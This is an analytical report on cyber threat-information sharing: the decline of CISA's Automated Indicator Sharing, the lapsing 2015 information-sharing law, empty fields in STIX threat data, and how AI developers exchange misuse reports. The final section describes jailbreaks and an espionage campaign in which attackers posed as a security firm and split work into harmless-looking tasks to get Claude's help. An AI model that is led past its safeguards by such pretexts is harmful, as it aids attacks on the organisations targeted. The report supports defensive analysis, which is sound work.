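The 2020 peak is also uncertain. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) reports that auditors could not trace the figure of 12.0 million items back to the databases. CISA had no direct access to those databases and had to ask a contractor for the total, because it had shut down its reporting dashboard in 2018 for lack of staff.

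### Why members left or kept quiet

Membership fell by half in 2021, a year before the volume collapsed. The inspector general blamed poor outreach. The Record reported that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and retaining contributors, and that in May 2022 the agency stopped promoting AIS without explanation. One major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. CISA also planned an online marketplace to advertise AIS but never launched it, according to FedScoop.

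The pause in May 2022 came too late to explain most of the losses, since 154 of the 304 members had already gone by the end of 2021. The lack of a strategy may have mattered earlier, but it better explains why few organisations joined than why so many left in one year. Some of the 304 may have been members only on paper. FedScoop reported that CISA abandoned an outreach guide partly because its information about members was inaccurate.

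Organisations that stayed had several reasons not to contribute. CISA officials told DHS OIG in 2025 that some federal agencies would share with other agencies but not with the public collection. Some were unwilling to spend staff time preparing their findings for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing unique to offer. Smaller agencies and companies often could not convert their reports into the required format, although they could have sent the same information by email.

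Companies also worried about the consequences of sharing. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, describes barriers the Justice Department encountered in 2023 and 2024. Some companies believed that cooperating with law enforcement could cause trouble with regulators, or that sharing threat information could raise antitrust issues, even though the law explicitly protected such sharing from antitrust claims at the time.

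### What the members received

In the 2022 review, most of the eight members the auditors interviewed said the indicators lacked context. An address might arrive without any explanation of what it had been used for or whether it was still dangerous. Members also complained of false positives, including items in the public collection that were known to be harmless. DHS OIG attributed the poor quality partly to the small number of fields contributors could fill in and partly to understaffing. Secrecy also contributed, because CISA could release an address from a classified source while the background stayed classified.

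CISA responded by expanding its list of items that AIS should never distribute, and in March 2022 it released a new version of AIS with more fields for context. But IC OIG found that many items the Commerce Department received in 2023 and 2024 still lacked enough information to tell whether they were relevant, and the department used other software to fill the gaps. CISA officials said members were bothered less by the volume than by the difficulty of finding items relevant to their own sector.

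The two departments with comparable figures received only a small part of the 2024 surge. The Energy Department received 274,972 items that year, equal to about 5 per cent of the federal collection. The Justice Department received 123,172, equal to about 2 per cent and a third fewer than in 2023. The departments may have filtered out the rest deliberately, which would mean that most of the platform's millions of items were of no interest to them.

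The evidence on delay is mixed. The DHS auditors checked 34 unclassified items from 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared all of them in a timely way. But the joint review counts sharing as timely if it happens in real time or "as quickly as operationally possible". An item could pass this test even if the attacker had been using the address for months before anybody reported it. One security team at the Treasury complained that information from CISA arrived weeks or months after attackers became active. That team had chosen not to connect to AIS and got CISA's indicators through AlienVault, the platform the COVID-19 coalition had used, so some of the delay may have occurred there.

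For the 2025 review, the auditors asked 135 organisations for feedback, and only ten replied. (They counted only 105 members for 2024 and do not explain the difference.) All ten replies came from private organisations, although 25 of those asked were federal. The private members interviewed called AIS useful and effective, but satisfied members may have been more likely to answer, and ten replies are too few to outweigh the complaints in the earlier reviews.

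### Is it worth $1 million a month?

AIS costs an average of $1 million a month to operate. In 2024, that came to about $1.20 for each item in the official total, or about $8 if the platform's contributions are left out. Neither figure measures value, because some items are far more useful than others. CISA acknowledged that AIS was not designed to record whether recipients used the indicators or found them helpful. The 2025 review therefore recommended that the agency assess the program's costs and benefits, and CISA promised to finish the assessment by June 2026.

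CISA maintains that automated exchange remains a priority. Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, wrote that the agency had "no immediate or near-term plans" to discontinue AIS and could legally operate it even without the 2015 law, according to CyberScoop's *Watchdog*. CISA intends to connect the service to a larger platform that would also carry commercial feeds, and to recruit members in critical sectors.

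The programme also reaches organisations that are not direct members. CyberScoop points out that some members are ISACs, which may pass indicators on to hundreds of firms, and other organisations receive the indicators through commercial security products. Dividing the annual cost by the 105 direct members gives about $114,000 each, close to the bottom of the range that high-end vendors charged a single customer. If the ISACs redistribute the indicators widely, the cost per organisation is far lower.

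This is a reasonable defence of the price, but it does not show that the items protect anyone. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators in 2024 because it judged that the cost exceeded any likely benefit. Nobody has published a comparable judgement on AIS.

### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required DHS to set up a system, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), to receive threat information from companies and other organisations. The Act also protects sharing outside AIS, including between two companies. CyberScoop reports that many industry groups consider these protections more important than AIS itself.

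If a bank wants to warn a competitor about an attack, its lawyers might worry that a customer whose data appears in the warning will sue, that competition authorities will ask why two rivals are exchanging information, or that a journalist will get the details from the government through a public records request. The Act shields companies from liability for sharing under its rules, exempts the sharing from antitrust law and exempts the shared information from federal and state disclosure requirements. In return, the bank must remove personal information that is not directly related to the threat.

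GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that federal agencies had met the Act's requirements for sharing threat information and removing personal data. The DHS inspector general also repeatedly found that CISA had met its basic obligations. These findings do not contradict the complaints about AIS, because an agency can have the required procedures and still distribute indicators that few people find useful.

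### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it first expired on 30 September 2025. Lawmakers then renewed it until 30 January 2026, let it lapse again, and extended it to 30 September 2026 through an annual spending law. The next temporary funding package moved the date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) confirmed on 23 November that the law was still due to expire on 11 December.

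A longer renewal has support from both parties but is stalled in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the responsible committee, will agree only if Congress also forbids the government to pressure social media companies over what their users post. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not, according to Starks's *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (2026). Others want to revise the Act's definitions, which do not mention artificial intelligence.

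Information that a company shared before a lapse remains protected, but the company can't rely on the Act to protect anything it shares during one. After the first expiry, Senator Gary Peters introduced a bill that would have applied the protections retroactively to cover the gap. A company deciding whether to share during a lapse could not know whether Congress would pass such a bill.

### Did the lapses reduce sharing?

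The evidence that they did is weak. CRS only predicted that companies might become less willing to share and that the market for some security services might collapse. The 35 business groups whose letter Starks describes argued that the speed of sharing depends on legal certainty, but they were campaigning for renewal and had an interest in stressing the danger.

The most direct evidence is the impression of Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence. Daniel told Roll Call in October 2026 that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, although uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding it. Daniel wanted the law renewed, which makes this admission more credible. But members of an established alliance already have lawyers, contracts and habits of cooperation, so a lapse probably affects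 them least. Any losses elsewhere would be hard to detect, because an organisation that decides not to start sharing leaves no record.

Daniel did notice fewer alerts from CISA over the same year, which he attributed to cuts in federal staff and budgets. A fall in government sharing since 2025 would therefore not prove that the lapses caused it. The AIS figures end in 2024, before the first lapse, so they can't be used to measure the lapses' effect.

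The number of AIS members fell from 304 to 88 between 2020 and 2023, while the Act was continuously in force, so the lapses did not cause the decline.

### Why the exchange was so fragile

Contribution to AIS was optional. When the large federal agency had security concerns about the transfer, it could stop contributing, and no other member had to replace its nine million items. The private platform could also leave. It supplied about 86 per cent of all items in 2024, which made AIS submissions more concentrated than even the COVID-19 coalition's. If it left, AIS would fall back to roughly its 2023 level.

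Members also received the same items whether or not they contributed. Suppose a company would have to spend $50,000 a year to prepare its indicators, and sharing them would save each of 100 other members $2,000. The members as a group would gain a net $150,000, but the company would lose $50,000. It would do better to keep reading other members' indicators and share none of its own. The platform probably spent much less on each item, because its customers' data was already in one system.

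Requiring every member to contribute, as private exchanges usually do, would change this calculation. A government service has good reason to avoid such a rule, because small organisations with nothing to offer may need the warnings most. CRS suggests that Congress could instead require security firms, cloud providers or operators of critical infrastructure to share. Congress passed a related law in 2022 that requires certain organisations to report cyber incidents to the government. A requirement to share would make contributions steadier, but members might meet it by sending large numbers of unexplained addresses, and AIS already had many of those.

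Legal protection was unstable from September 2025 onwards. An organisation considering joining AIS has to pay for the server, staff and legal review upfront, but the protection that justifies the expense may last only a few months. This gives newcomers a reason to wait, and AIS cannot reduce its dependence on one platform without them.

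## How the standard format for threat data was used in practice

Some organisations did not contribute to Automated Indicator Sharing because they could not convert their findings into the required format, Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX). Members complained that the indicators they received lacked context, although STIX has fields for most of what was missing, such as who is behind an attack, how they work and how long an indicator stays valid. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about six million STIX objects from ten public sources and found that producers left most of these fields empty and published almost nothing but bare indicators.

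### One attack as a STIX record

A STIX record consists of objects, each describing one thing, and links between them. OASIS's *Threat Actor Leveraging Attack Patterns and Malware*, a worked example from the standards body that maintains STIX, describes an attacker called Adversary Bravo, who sends phishing emails to install Poison Ivy, a program for controlling a victim's computer remotely. In their conference slides, Jin and colleagues use the same attacker and add an indicator. Together, the two versions give this record:

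| Object | Main contents | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The hash of a Poison Ivy file | "Indicates" the malware |
| Malware | Poison Ivy, a remote access program | |
| Threat actor | Adversary Bravo, "spy" and "criminal" | "Uses" the malware and the attack pattern |
| Attack pattern | Phishing, number 98 in a public dictionary of attack methods | |

Each object has its own identifier. A link is an object that holds the identifiers of the two objects it joins and a word for how they are related.

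Suppose a hospital's security software finds a file with this hash. If the hospital received only the indicator, its analyst knows that the file is malicious and can delete it. With the whole record, the analyst also learns that somebody may have been controlling the computer and probably got in through an email, and so has reason to search other employees' inboxes for that email.

Organisations usually exchange STIX objects through TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). A TAXII server holds collections of objects, and a recipient's software can request everything added since a given time. The designers also planned channels, through which a server would push new objects to subscribers. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) only reserves keywords for channels and leaves the service to a later version.

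Producers can mark information with a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far recipients may pass it on. Red restricts it to the people who received it, amber allows them to share it within their organisation and with clients who need it, green allows sharing within a wider community, and clear sets no limit. STIX can attach a colour to a whole object or to single fields, and OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Examples* include an indicator with three colours. A bank could therefore share an attacker's address widely while restricting the description that reveals the bank as the victim. The colours are only requests, and no software prevents someone from forwarding a red item.

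The main alternative to STIX is MISP, the Malware Information Sharing Platform, which has its own format and free software for exchanging data. Jin and colleagues did not measure how people use MISP.

### Why there are two versions

The American non-profit MITRE introduced STIX 1 in 2012, and OASIS standardised STIX 2 in 2017. According to OASIS's *The Transition to STIX/TAXII 2*, the first version was hard to implement because almost every field was optional and producers could express the same thing in several ways. One producer might describe a technique inside an indicator, while another might describe it separately and refer to it from the indicator, so the recipient's software had to handle both.

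STIX 2 requires more fields, offers fewer ways to express the same thing and keeps every object separate. It also replaces XML, a wordy text format, with the simpler JSON. The most useful change for sharing is that links are now separate objects. In STIX 1, a link was part of one of the objects it joined, and only that object's creator could change it. In STIX 2, an analyst at the hospital could publish a link between one company's indicator and another company's description of an attacker.

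TAXII changed at the same time. TAXII 1 servers exchange XML messages, while TAXII 2 servers answer requests in JSON, and software written for one cannot read replies from the other. Jin and colleagues therefore state that a TAXII server cannot share both versions of STIX. One machine can still run both protocols side by side, using programs such as DARWIS TAXII, but the operator then has to maintain two sets of data or convert one into the other. OASIS describes its own converter from STIX 1 to STIX 2 as a best-effort tool. STIX 1 was slow to disappear, and it accounted for about 70 per cent of the objects that Jin and colleagues collected.

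### What ten public sources published

Jin and colleagues found 84 services that supported STIX. Of these, 23 were unreachable, 19 were closed or charged for access, and 32 used STIX without publishing any data. The remaining ten (seven TAXII servers and three online repositories) had published 10.4 million objects between October 2014 and April 2023. Removing duplicates left 6.4 million.

Three sources supplied 87 per cent of the original objects. One of them, Hail a TAXII, had contributed more than a third of the total when it stopped publishing in June 2022.

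The researchers counted two objects as duplicates if they had the same identifier or the same essential content, such as the same file hash. Within individual sources, 37.89 per cent of objects were duplicates, compared with 4.10 per cent across sources. The low rate across sources agrees with the earlier studies of overlap. Some of the duplication within sources may be deliberate, because listing an address again can show that it is still active. However, STIX has a separate object for this purpose, called a sighting, which organisations can use to report that they have seen an existing indicator. Only 1,273 of the 2.5 million STIX 2 objects were sightings.

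Together, the ten sources produced an average of 2,063 unique objects a day. Jin and colleagues call this far too few, because the testing institute AV-TEST registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs every day. The comparison is rough, since many new programs are trivial variations on old ones. One type of ransomware cited in the paper produced a new variant every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day, and a single good description of its behaviour could have covered them all. But the sources rarely published such descriptions.

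According to the paper's summary, malware signatures (mostly file hashes) and URLs (full web addresses) made up more than 90 per cent of the data. The detailed results instead show that 97 per cent of the objects were indicators of some kind, including internet addresses and domain names. In a sample of 672,985 indicators from 2020 to 2022, URLs and file hashes made up 69 per cent.

### Prompt URLs and late hashes

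To measure delay, the researchers compared each indicator's date with the date someone first submitted the same item to VirusTotal. About 72 per cent of the 374,973 URLs appeared in STIX no later than on VirusTotal. This result probably reflects one contributor more than it reflects STIX. The volunteer site PhishTank supplied about 87 per cent of the URLs in the 2020 to 2022 sample, which is almost the same size as the set used to measure delay.

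The sources usually listed file hashes much later than VirusTotal did. Jin and colleagues traced two well-known programs, Mirai, which hijacks cameras and routers, and the ransomware WannaCry. Only two of the ten sources listed the earliest known samples, taking 43 and 55 days for Mirai and 96 and 109 days for WannaCry. The WannaCry delays may look worse than they were, because the sample was an early version from February 2017 and the worldwide outbreak came in May. The sources listed later variants faster, after 10 to 50 days on average.

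The paper also concludes that producers share STIX data within two to four days of an incident, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a statistical test of whether the daily number of incidents on Malpedia, a public reference on malicious software, helped predict the daily number of STIX objects a few days later. The test did not follow individual threats from incident to record, and the delays for Mirai and WannaCry were far longer.

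### The fields that producers left empty

| Information in an indicator | STIX 1 | STIX 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The item to look for | 99.92% | 100% |
| Who produced the indicator | 51.28% | 10.20% |
| The related technique or malware | 34.76% | Given through links |
| The stage of the attack | Not reported | 17.13% |
| When the indicator expires | Not reported | 1.43% |
| A separate detection rule | 0.09% | No separate field |

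A detection rule describes suspicious activity for monitoring software to look for, such as a certain sequence of characters in network traffic. A good rule can keep working after the attacker moves to a new server. Only 3,482 of the 3.8 million STIX 1 indicators (0.09 per cent) included a detection rule. The others could still be useful to automatic systems, because a firewall can block an address without one. The figure does not apply to STIX 2, in which every indicator must contain a pattern that software can match. That pattern may be as simple as a single address, though, and the paper does not report how many were more sophisticated.

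The missing expiry dates may do more damage, because out-of-date entries can become false positives. STIX 2 lets the producer state when an indicator stops being valid, but almost 99 per cent of indicators had no expiry date, so recipients had to guess when those indicators expired.

Links between objects were also rare. The STIX 2 data contained 2.3 million indicators and 47,666 links, so even if every link had joined a different indicator to something else, about 98 per cent of indicators would have had none. Some of the unlinked indicators may have been grouped under a common description in one of the 57,165 report objects. Only 1,442 objects across both versions of STIX were dedicated to attackers.

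### How the researchers found mistakes

The best-known error figure, that 19 per cent of threat actor data was wrong, comes from a check of names. Jin and colleagues compiled 2,111 names of attackers and 4,071 names of malicious programs from three public references, one of them from the MISP project. They then looked up the name in each threat actor object and counted it as wrong if it belonged to a program or technique. A record that named the program WannaCry as the attacker would count as wrong. There were only 1,442 threat actor objects to check, so 19 per cent is about 270 of them. The check could detect when producers had put a name in the wrong kind of object, but not when they had blamed the wrong attacker.

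The researchers compared STIX records with 4,042 reports by security companies such as Kaspersky. When a report and a record mentioned the same indicator, the researchers checked whether the record linked it to the same attacker or program as the report.

| Connection checked | Cases | Agreed with the report |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker, STIX 1 | 17,737 | 90% |
| Attacker, STIX 2 | 27,352 | 46% |
| Technique or malware, STIX 1 | 10,632 | 34% |
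| Malware, STIX 2 | 1,661 | 5% |

These results are more worrying than the 19 per cent, although a disagreement is not always a mistake. The producer and the security company may have used different names for the same thing. About 60 per cent of the malware names in the STIX data matched nothing in the reference lists. Some producers had kept only fragments of names, and others had misspelled them, as in "Wancry".

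According to the paper, over half of the indicators whose free-text descriptions contained a keyword, such as the name of an attacker, program or target, did not also record that information in the proper field. One record was titled "Dtrack and ATMDtrack ATM Malware Linked to Lazarus" but had no object for either the malware or the attacker. A person can understand the title at once, but software can process it only as a string of text. The share varied with the kind of information. In STIX 2, 98 per cent of the indicators that mentioned an attack technique did so only in the description. The researchers identified these cases by keyword search, and a manual check of 100 descriptions found the method to be right 87 per cent of the time.

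Writing in this way does not break the rules of STIX, so it is a missed opportunity more than an error.

Jin and colleagues looked up the 672,985 indicators from 2020 to 2022 on VirusTotal to check whether they were malicious. At least one scanner had flagged 97 per cent of the URLs and 78 per cent of the file hashes, but only 51 per cent of the IP addresses and 40 per cent of the domain names. VirusTotal had no record of most of the remaining hashes. The unflagged addresses and domains may have been harmless, or the scanners may have missed them.

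The researchers suggest that producers would be more careful if they had to attach their names to their data. Their evidence is that scanners flagged 99.79 per cent of URLs from a named producer and 77.74 per cent of the rest. But all of the named URLs came from PhishTank, so the comparison shows only that PhishTank was accurate. The comparison may also be partly circular, if some of the scanners use PhishTank's public list.

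### One group of hackers, many names

Even a producer who fills in the attacker's name correctly may use a name the recipient doesn't know. *Decoding The Naming Game*, by the consultancy Forrester, gives four vendors' names for the same espionage group: APT29 (Mandiant), Cozy Bear (CrowdStrike), Midnight Blizzard (Microsoft) and Cloaked Ursa (Palo Alto Networks). Since July 2026, Google, which owns Mandiant, has called the group Ice Relic.

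Most large vendors now give hacking groups names whose second word shows the group's origin or motive. CyberScoop's *Google's solution to hacker name confusion?* explains that CrowdStrike uses animals, with Panda for China and Bear for Russia, while Microsoft uses weather, with Typhoon for China and Blizzard for Russia. Google's equivalents are Castle and Relic, which it introduced because it had two naming systems of its own, one from Mandiant and one from its Threat Analysis Group.

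Vendors give the same group different names partly for marketing reasons and partly because they see different attacks. Suppose one company investigates break-ins at European ministries and another investigates break-ins at Asian telephone companies. Each names the group it has found, and neither can tell from its own data that the same people are behind both. If the second company later discovers that two separate groups attacked the telephone companies and splits its group in two, any table that listed the two original names as equivalent becomes wrong.

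In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike published a table matching their names for the same attackers. CrowdStrike reported that analysts from the two companies had worked through more than 80 groups together. This method is better than that of most earlier tables, whose compilers had to judge from public reports whether two companies meant the same group. Such judgements produced many of the false equivalences that Roa and colleagues found, and the study of two commercial vendors had to rely on a table compiled this way.

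The companies made the table to translate between their naming systems, not to agree on common names. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* calls it a starting point and promises contributions from Google and Palo Alto Networks. The table will need constant maintenance. Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report Volume 2025 Number 4* (2025) points out that threat groups cooperate and change their methods, that vendors' views of them also change, and that companies will find it hard to compare findings while protecting their own data. A year after the table appeared, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) still warned that direct comparisons between vendors' groups are "rarely possible".

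Nobody has measured whether the table has improved shared data. The STIX study ended two years before the table appeared. Because the table lists attackers, it would not have helped with the malware names, which were harder to match.

### Do closed exchanges use the format better?

Jin and colleagues studied only free, public data and acknowledge that commercial sources might differ. A vendor whose customers pay for context has a motive to provide it, and the two vendors that Bouwman and colleagues compared named an attacker for most of their indicators. A closed group can also share details that its members would not publish, such as how an attacker got into a particular company.

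But restricting access does not ensure that shared data includes context, since many items in Automated Indicator Sharing still lacked it after CISA added fields for it. The ten public sources are therefore probably a poor guide to the best paid data, but a better guide to exchanges that distribute other people's indicators in bulk.

The study also measured only what producers published, so it can't show how many of the organisations that downloaded the data would have used richer records.

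### Why richer records were rare

Filling in the fields takes effort from the producer and mostly benefits others. An analyst who has just dealt with an attack already knows what the malicious file did and how it arrived. Copying the file's hash into a form takes a minute, but describing the technique, checking the attacker's name and adding the links might take hours. None of this makes the analyst's own company safer. Jin and colleagues cite a project in which three full-time annotators took five months to label 133 threat reports, which is more than two working days of one person's time per report. Labelling for research is probably more thorough than a company would need, but even a tenth of that effort is a lot for an organisation that handles many incidents a week.

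The pattern of empty fields supports this explanation. Every indicator had the date it became valid, which STIX 2 requires, but almost none had the optional expiry date. Convenience also matters. The researchers found that sources described the same threat with different fields, apparently because their web forms had different options and defaults. OASIS could make more fields compulsory, but producers who don't know the answer, or don't want to spend time on it, can still enter something meaningless.

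The other cause is that people can use the same format without agreeing on what its terms mean. STIX 1 came with 18 standard terms for types of malware, but the producers in the study used two of them, often preferring their own words. A shared dictionary could fix much of that. Jin and colleagues recommend one, along with a public register of malicious programs. Attackers' names are harder to standardise because the disagreement is partly about facts. STIX has a field for the name of a threat actor, but two companies can fill it in correctly by their own standards and still not know whether they are describing the same people.

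## How AI companies exchange reports of misuse

Producers of STIX data often left out context because writing it down took too long. AI developers start with much more context because they can read the conversations in which people misuse their systems. Since March 2025, six of them have had an agreement to exchange some of what they learn, and several also publish reports on users they have banned. Nobody has publicly measured how well either channel works, so a comparison with threat feeds has to rely on the terms of the agreement, the published cases and the causes of failure identified in cybersecurity.

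### What the six companies agreed to share

The agreement was negotiated through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. All member firms signed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, after their experts and lawyers had worked out what they could exchange. Sharing is voluntary and covers:

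- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards
- threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them, including information about suspected attackers and their indicators
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking or in developing biological weapons

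Much everyday misuse does not clearly fit any of these. A scammer who asks a chatbot for affectionate messages to send to victims is not breaking into the model, and writing such messages is not a dangerous capability. The same is true of a propagandist who asks for a hundred political comments. The boundary may be looser in practice, because the Forum also helped notify researchers at other firms about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which regularly describe fraud and influence campaigns.

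The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards, all restricted to safety and security purposes. A company that explains how its model fails may also reveal how the model works, and these limits are meant to stop a competitor from using that knowledge to build a better product.

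Companies outside the Forum can't take part yet. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member. The Forum plans to extend the exchange to other frontier developers.

### What they have exchanged

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged information of all three kinds, including security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes in biology and computer security. Three months later, the Forum said that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms, but gave no examples.

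The Frontier Model Forum has not published how many items members exchanged, how many members contributed, how long warnings took or how often they were wrong. None of the titles on its *Publications* page indicates an evaluation of the exchange. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public record whether all six members contributed every week or one supplied nearly everything, as happened in Automated Indicator Sharing.

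The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, argued in written evidence to Congress that such channels should favour "signal rather than volume" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The experience of exchanges that distributed millions of unexplained addresses supports this advice. The number of items shared would therefore be a poor measure of success. The Forum could publish the median delay, or the share of warnings that led a recipient to change something, without revealing the warnings' contents.

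### Copying a model through its answers

The most detailed accounts of cooperation in 2026 are about distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The industry calls it adversarial distillation when somebody copies another company's model this way without permission.

Someone trying to copy a model opens many accounts under false identities, often through resellers, and sends thousands or millions of prompts. Many prompts ask the model to explain its reasoning step by step, because the explanations are more useful for training than the answers alone. The copier then trains a new model on the collected text. The new model gains some of the original's abilities, but not necessarily its safeguards.

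Google and OpenAI described distillation attacks on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic could identify the campaigns only by looking at many accounts together, where it found, for example, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

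Distillation is a strong case for sharing because a copier could spread the same accounts across several labs, so that each lab would see a smaller part of the pattern. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts. The exchange seems to have been limited. According to Just Security, Meserole told Congress that, because of concerns about competition law, members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

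Even if AI companies exchanged all their account data, they would miss some copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct attacks. Those people may have been ordinary customers, in which case no company had a suspicious account to report.

### What the public misuse reports disclose

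The companies' public reports are easier to examine than their private exchange. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

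These details are most useful to editors, who can check an unfamiliar contributor's identity, and to social media companies, which can look for accounts promoting the articles. They are less useful to another AI lab. To check whether the same people were using its chatbot, the lab would need their contact or payment details, or a description of their prompts precise enough to search with.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is more useful to other labs. It describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers claimed to work for a legitimate security company and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Other developers can test whether their safeguards would detect this method. But Anthropic did not publish the addresses or file hashes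 involved, so some security researchers criticised the report for giving them nothing to look for in their own networks.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) is closer to ordinary threat intelligence and came from a team that also investigates conventional hacking. It names malicious programs that query AI models while running and explains how the programs work. A company that has never built an AI model can use this information to look for these programs on its computers.

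These reports can all reach the public months after detection. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account about two months later, on 13 November. Google identified PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code, in early June and described it in November. OpenAI published its main reports that year in February, June and October, so a case found just after one report could go unpublished for about four months. These delays are upper limits on how long other companies waited to learn of a case, because a developer can warn victims, authorities or other labs privately before it publishes. Anthropic, for example, notified affected organisations during its ten-day investigation.

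The companies also choose which cases to publish, and can publish only cases they have detected. Readers therefore can't tell from a report with ten examples whether the company found most of the misuse on its service or a small fraction of it.

### One operation seen from two sides

Two companies' views of the same attackers can have little in common, as an operation from 2025 shows. OpenAI's October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described accounts whose activity matched that of a Chinese hacking group. The security companies Proofpoint and Volexity call the group UNK_DropPitch and UTA0388, respectively.

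OpenAI saw the users preparing their attacks when they asked ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and to help with tools for controlling computers remotely. In *APT Meets GPT* (2025), Volexity described emails that its customers had received from invented researchers at invented organisations, and the malicious program that the emails were meant to install. Some of the messages made so little sense that Volexity concluded a language model had probably helped to produce them.

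OpenAI could read the requests but could not tell from them who opened the emails, while Volexity had the emails and the program but not the conversations behind them. An exact comparison of OpenAI's account names with Volexity's file hashes would have found no overlap, although both companies' records described the same group. Analysts had to compare what the attackers were doing to find the match.

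For an AI developer, a security company may therefore be a better partner than another AI developer. Google and Microsoft have an advantage because they run AI services and also investigate attacks on their customers. The Forum's exchange so far includes no independent security companies.

### Matching accounts between two labs

Suppose two labs want to measure how much their misuse data overlaps. Over the same month, Lab A bans 200 accounts for fraud and Lab B bans 300. To avoid revealing customers' details to each other, the labs each hash the accounts' email addresses, phone numbers and payment details with a shared secret key. They compare the hashes and find 12 matches. Assume for now that nobody has more than one account at each lab.

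This kind of matching misses people who used a different email address and card at each lab. The table shows the result if it misses half of the true pairs, meaning 24 people were actually on both lists.

| | If 12 matches are all there are | If 24 pairs exist |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of A in B | 12/200 = 6% | 24/200 = 12% |
| Overlap of B in A | 12/300 = 4% | 24/300 = 8% |
| Exclusive contribution of A | 94% | 88% |
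| Different people on the two lists | 488 | 476 |
| Estimated number of such people in total | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Share that the labs found together | 10% | 19% |

The last two rows use the capture-recapture method applied earlier to the two commercial vendors. Even if both labs' data are completely accurate, missing half of the pairs halves the measured overlap, doubles the estimated number of fraudsters and makes the labs' joint coverage look about half as good as it is.

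Matching can also produce false pairs. If a reseller opened accounts at both labs with one card and sold them to different people, the hashes would match although the users were unconnected. Suppose that four of the 12 matches are false and that the method still misses half of the true pairs. With eight correct matches, there would be 16 true pairs, and the overlaps would be 8 per cent and about 5 per cent.

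The result also depends on whether the labs count accounts or groups. If Lab A's 200 accounts belong to 20 groups, Lab B's 300 belong to 25, and five groups appear on both lists, those five are 25 per cent of Lab A's groups and 20 per cent of Lab B's. Groups are a better unit for judging whether the labs face the same attackers, but the labs would first have to agree which accounts belong together, a problem threat intelligence vendors have struggled with for years.

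### Which of the old causes are present?

Like threat feed providers, AI labs observe different activity, because each sees only its own users. This difference kept the overlap between threat feeds low. Google's services gained little from one another's data partly because they faced different kinds of abuse. The leading chatbots have similar functions and might attract the same people, so the labs' data could plausibly overlap more, but no published data confirms this.

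Attackers also divide their work between services. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos, apparently for another company's model. The group in the phishing case looked into automating more of its work with DeepSeek. In cases like these, each provider has only part of the evidence, which may look harmless on its own. If an attacker moves to a second lab after the first bans it, a quick warning could be very valuable because it would reach the second lab before most of the damage.

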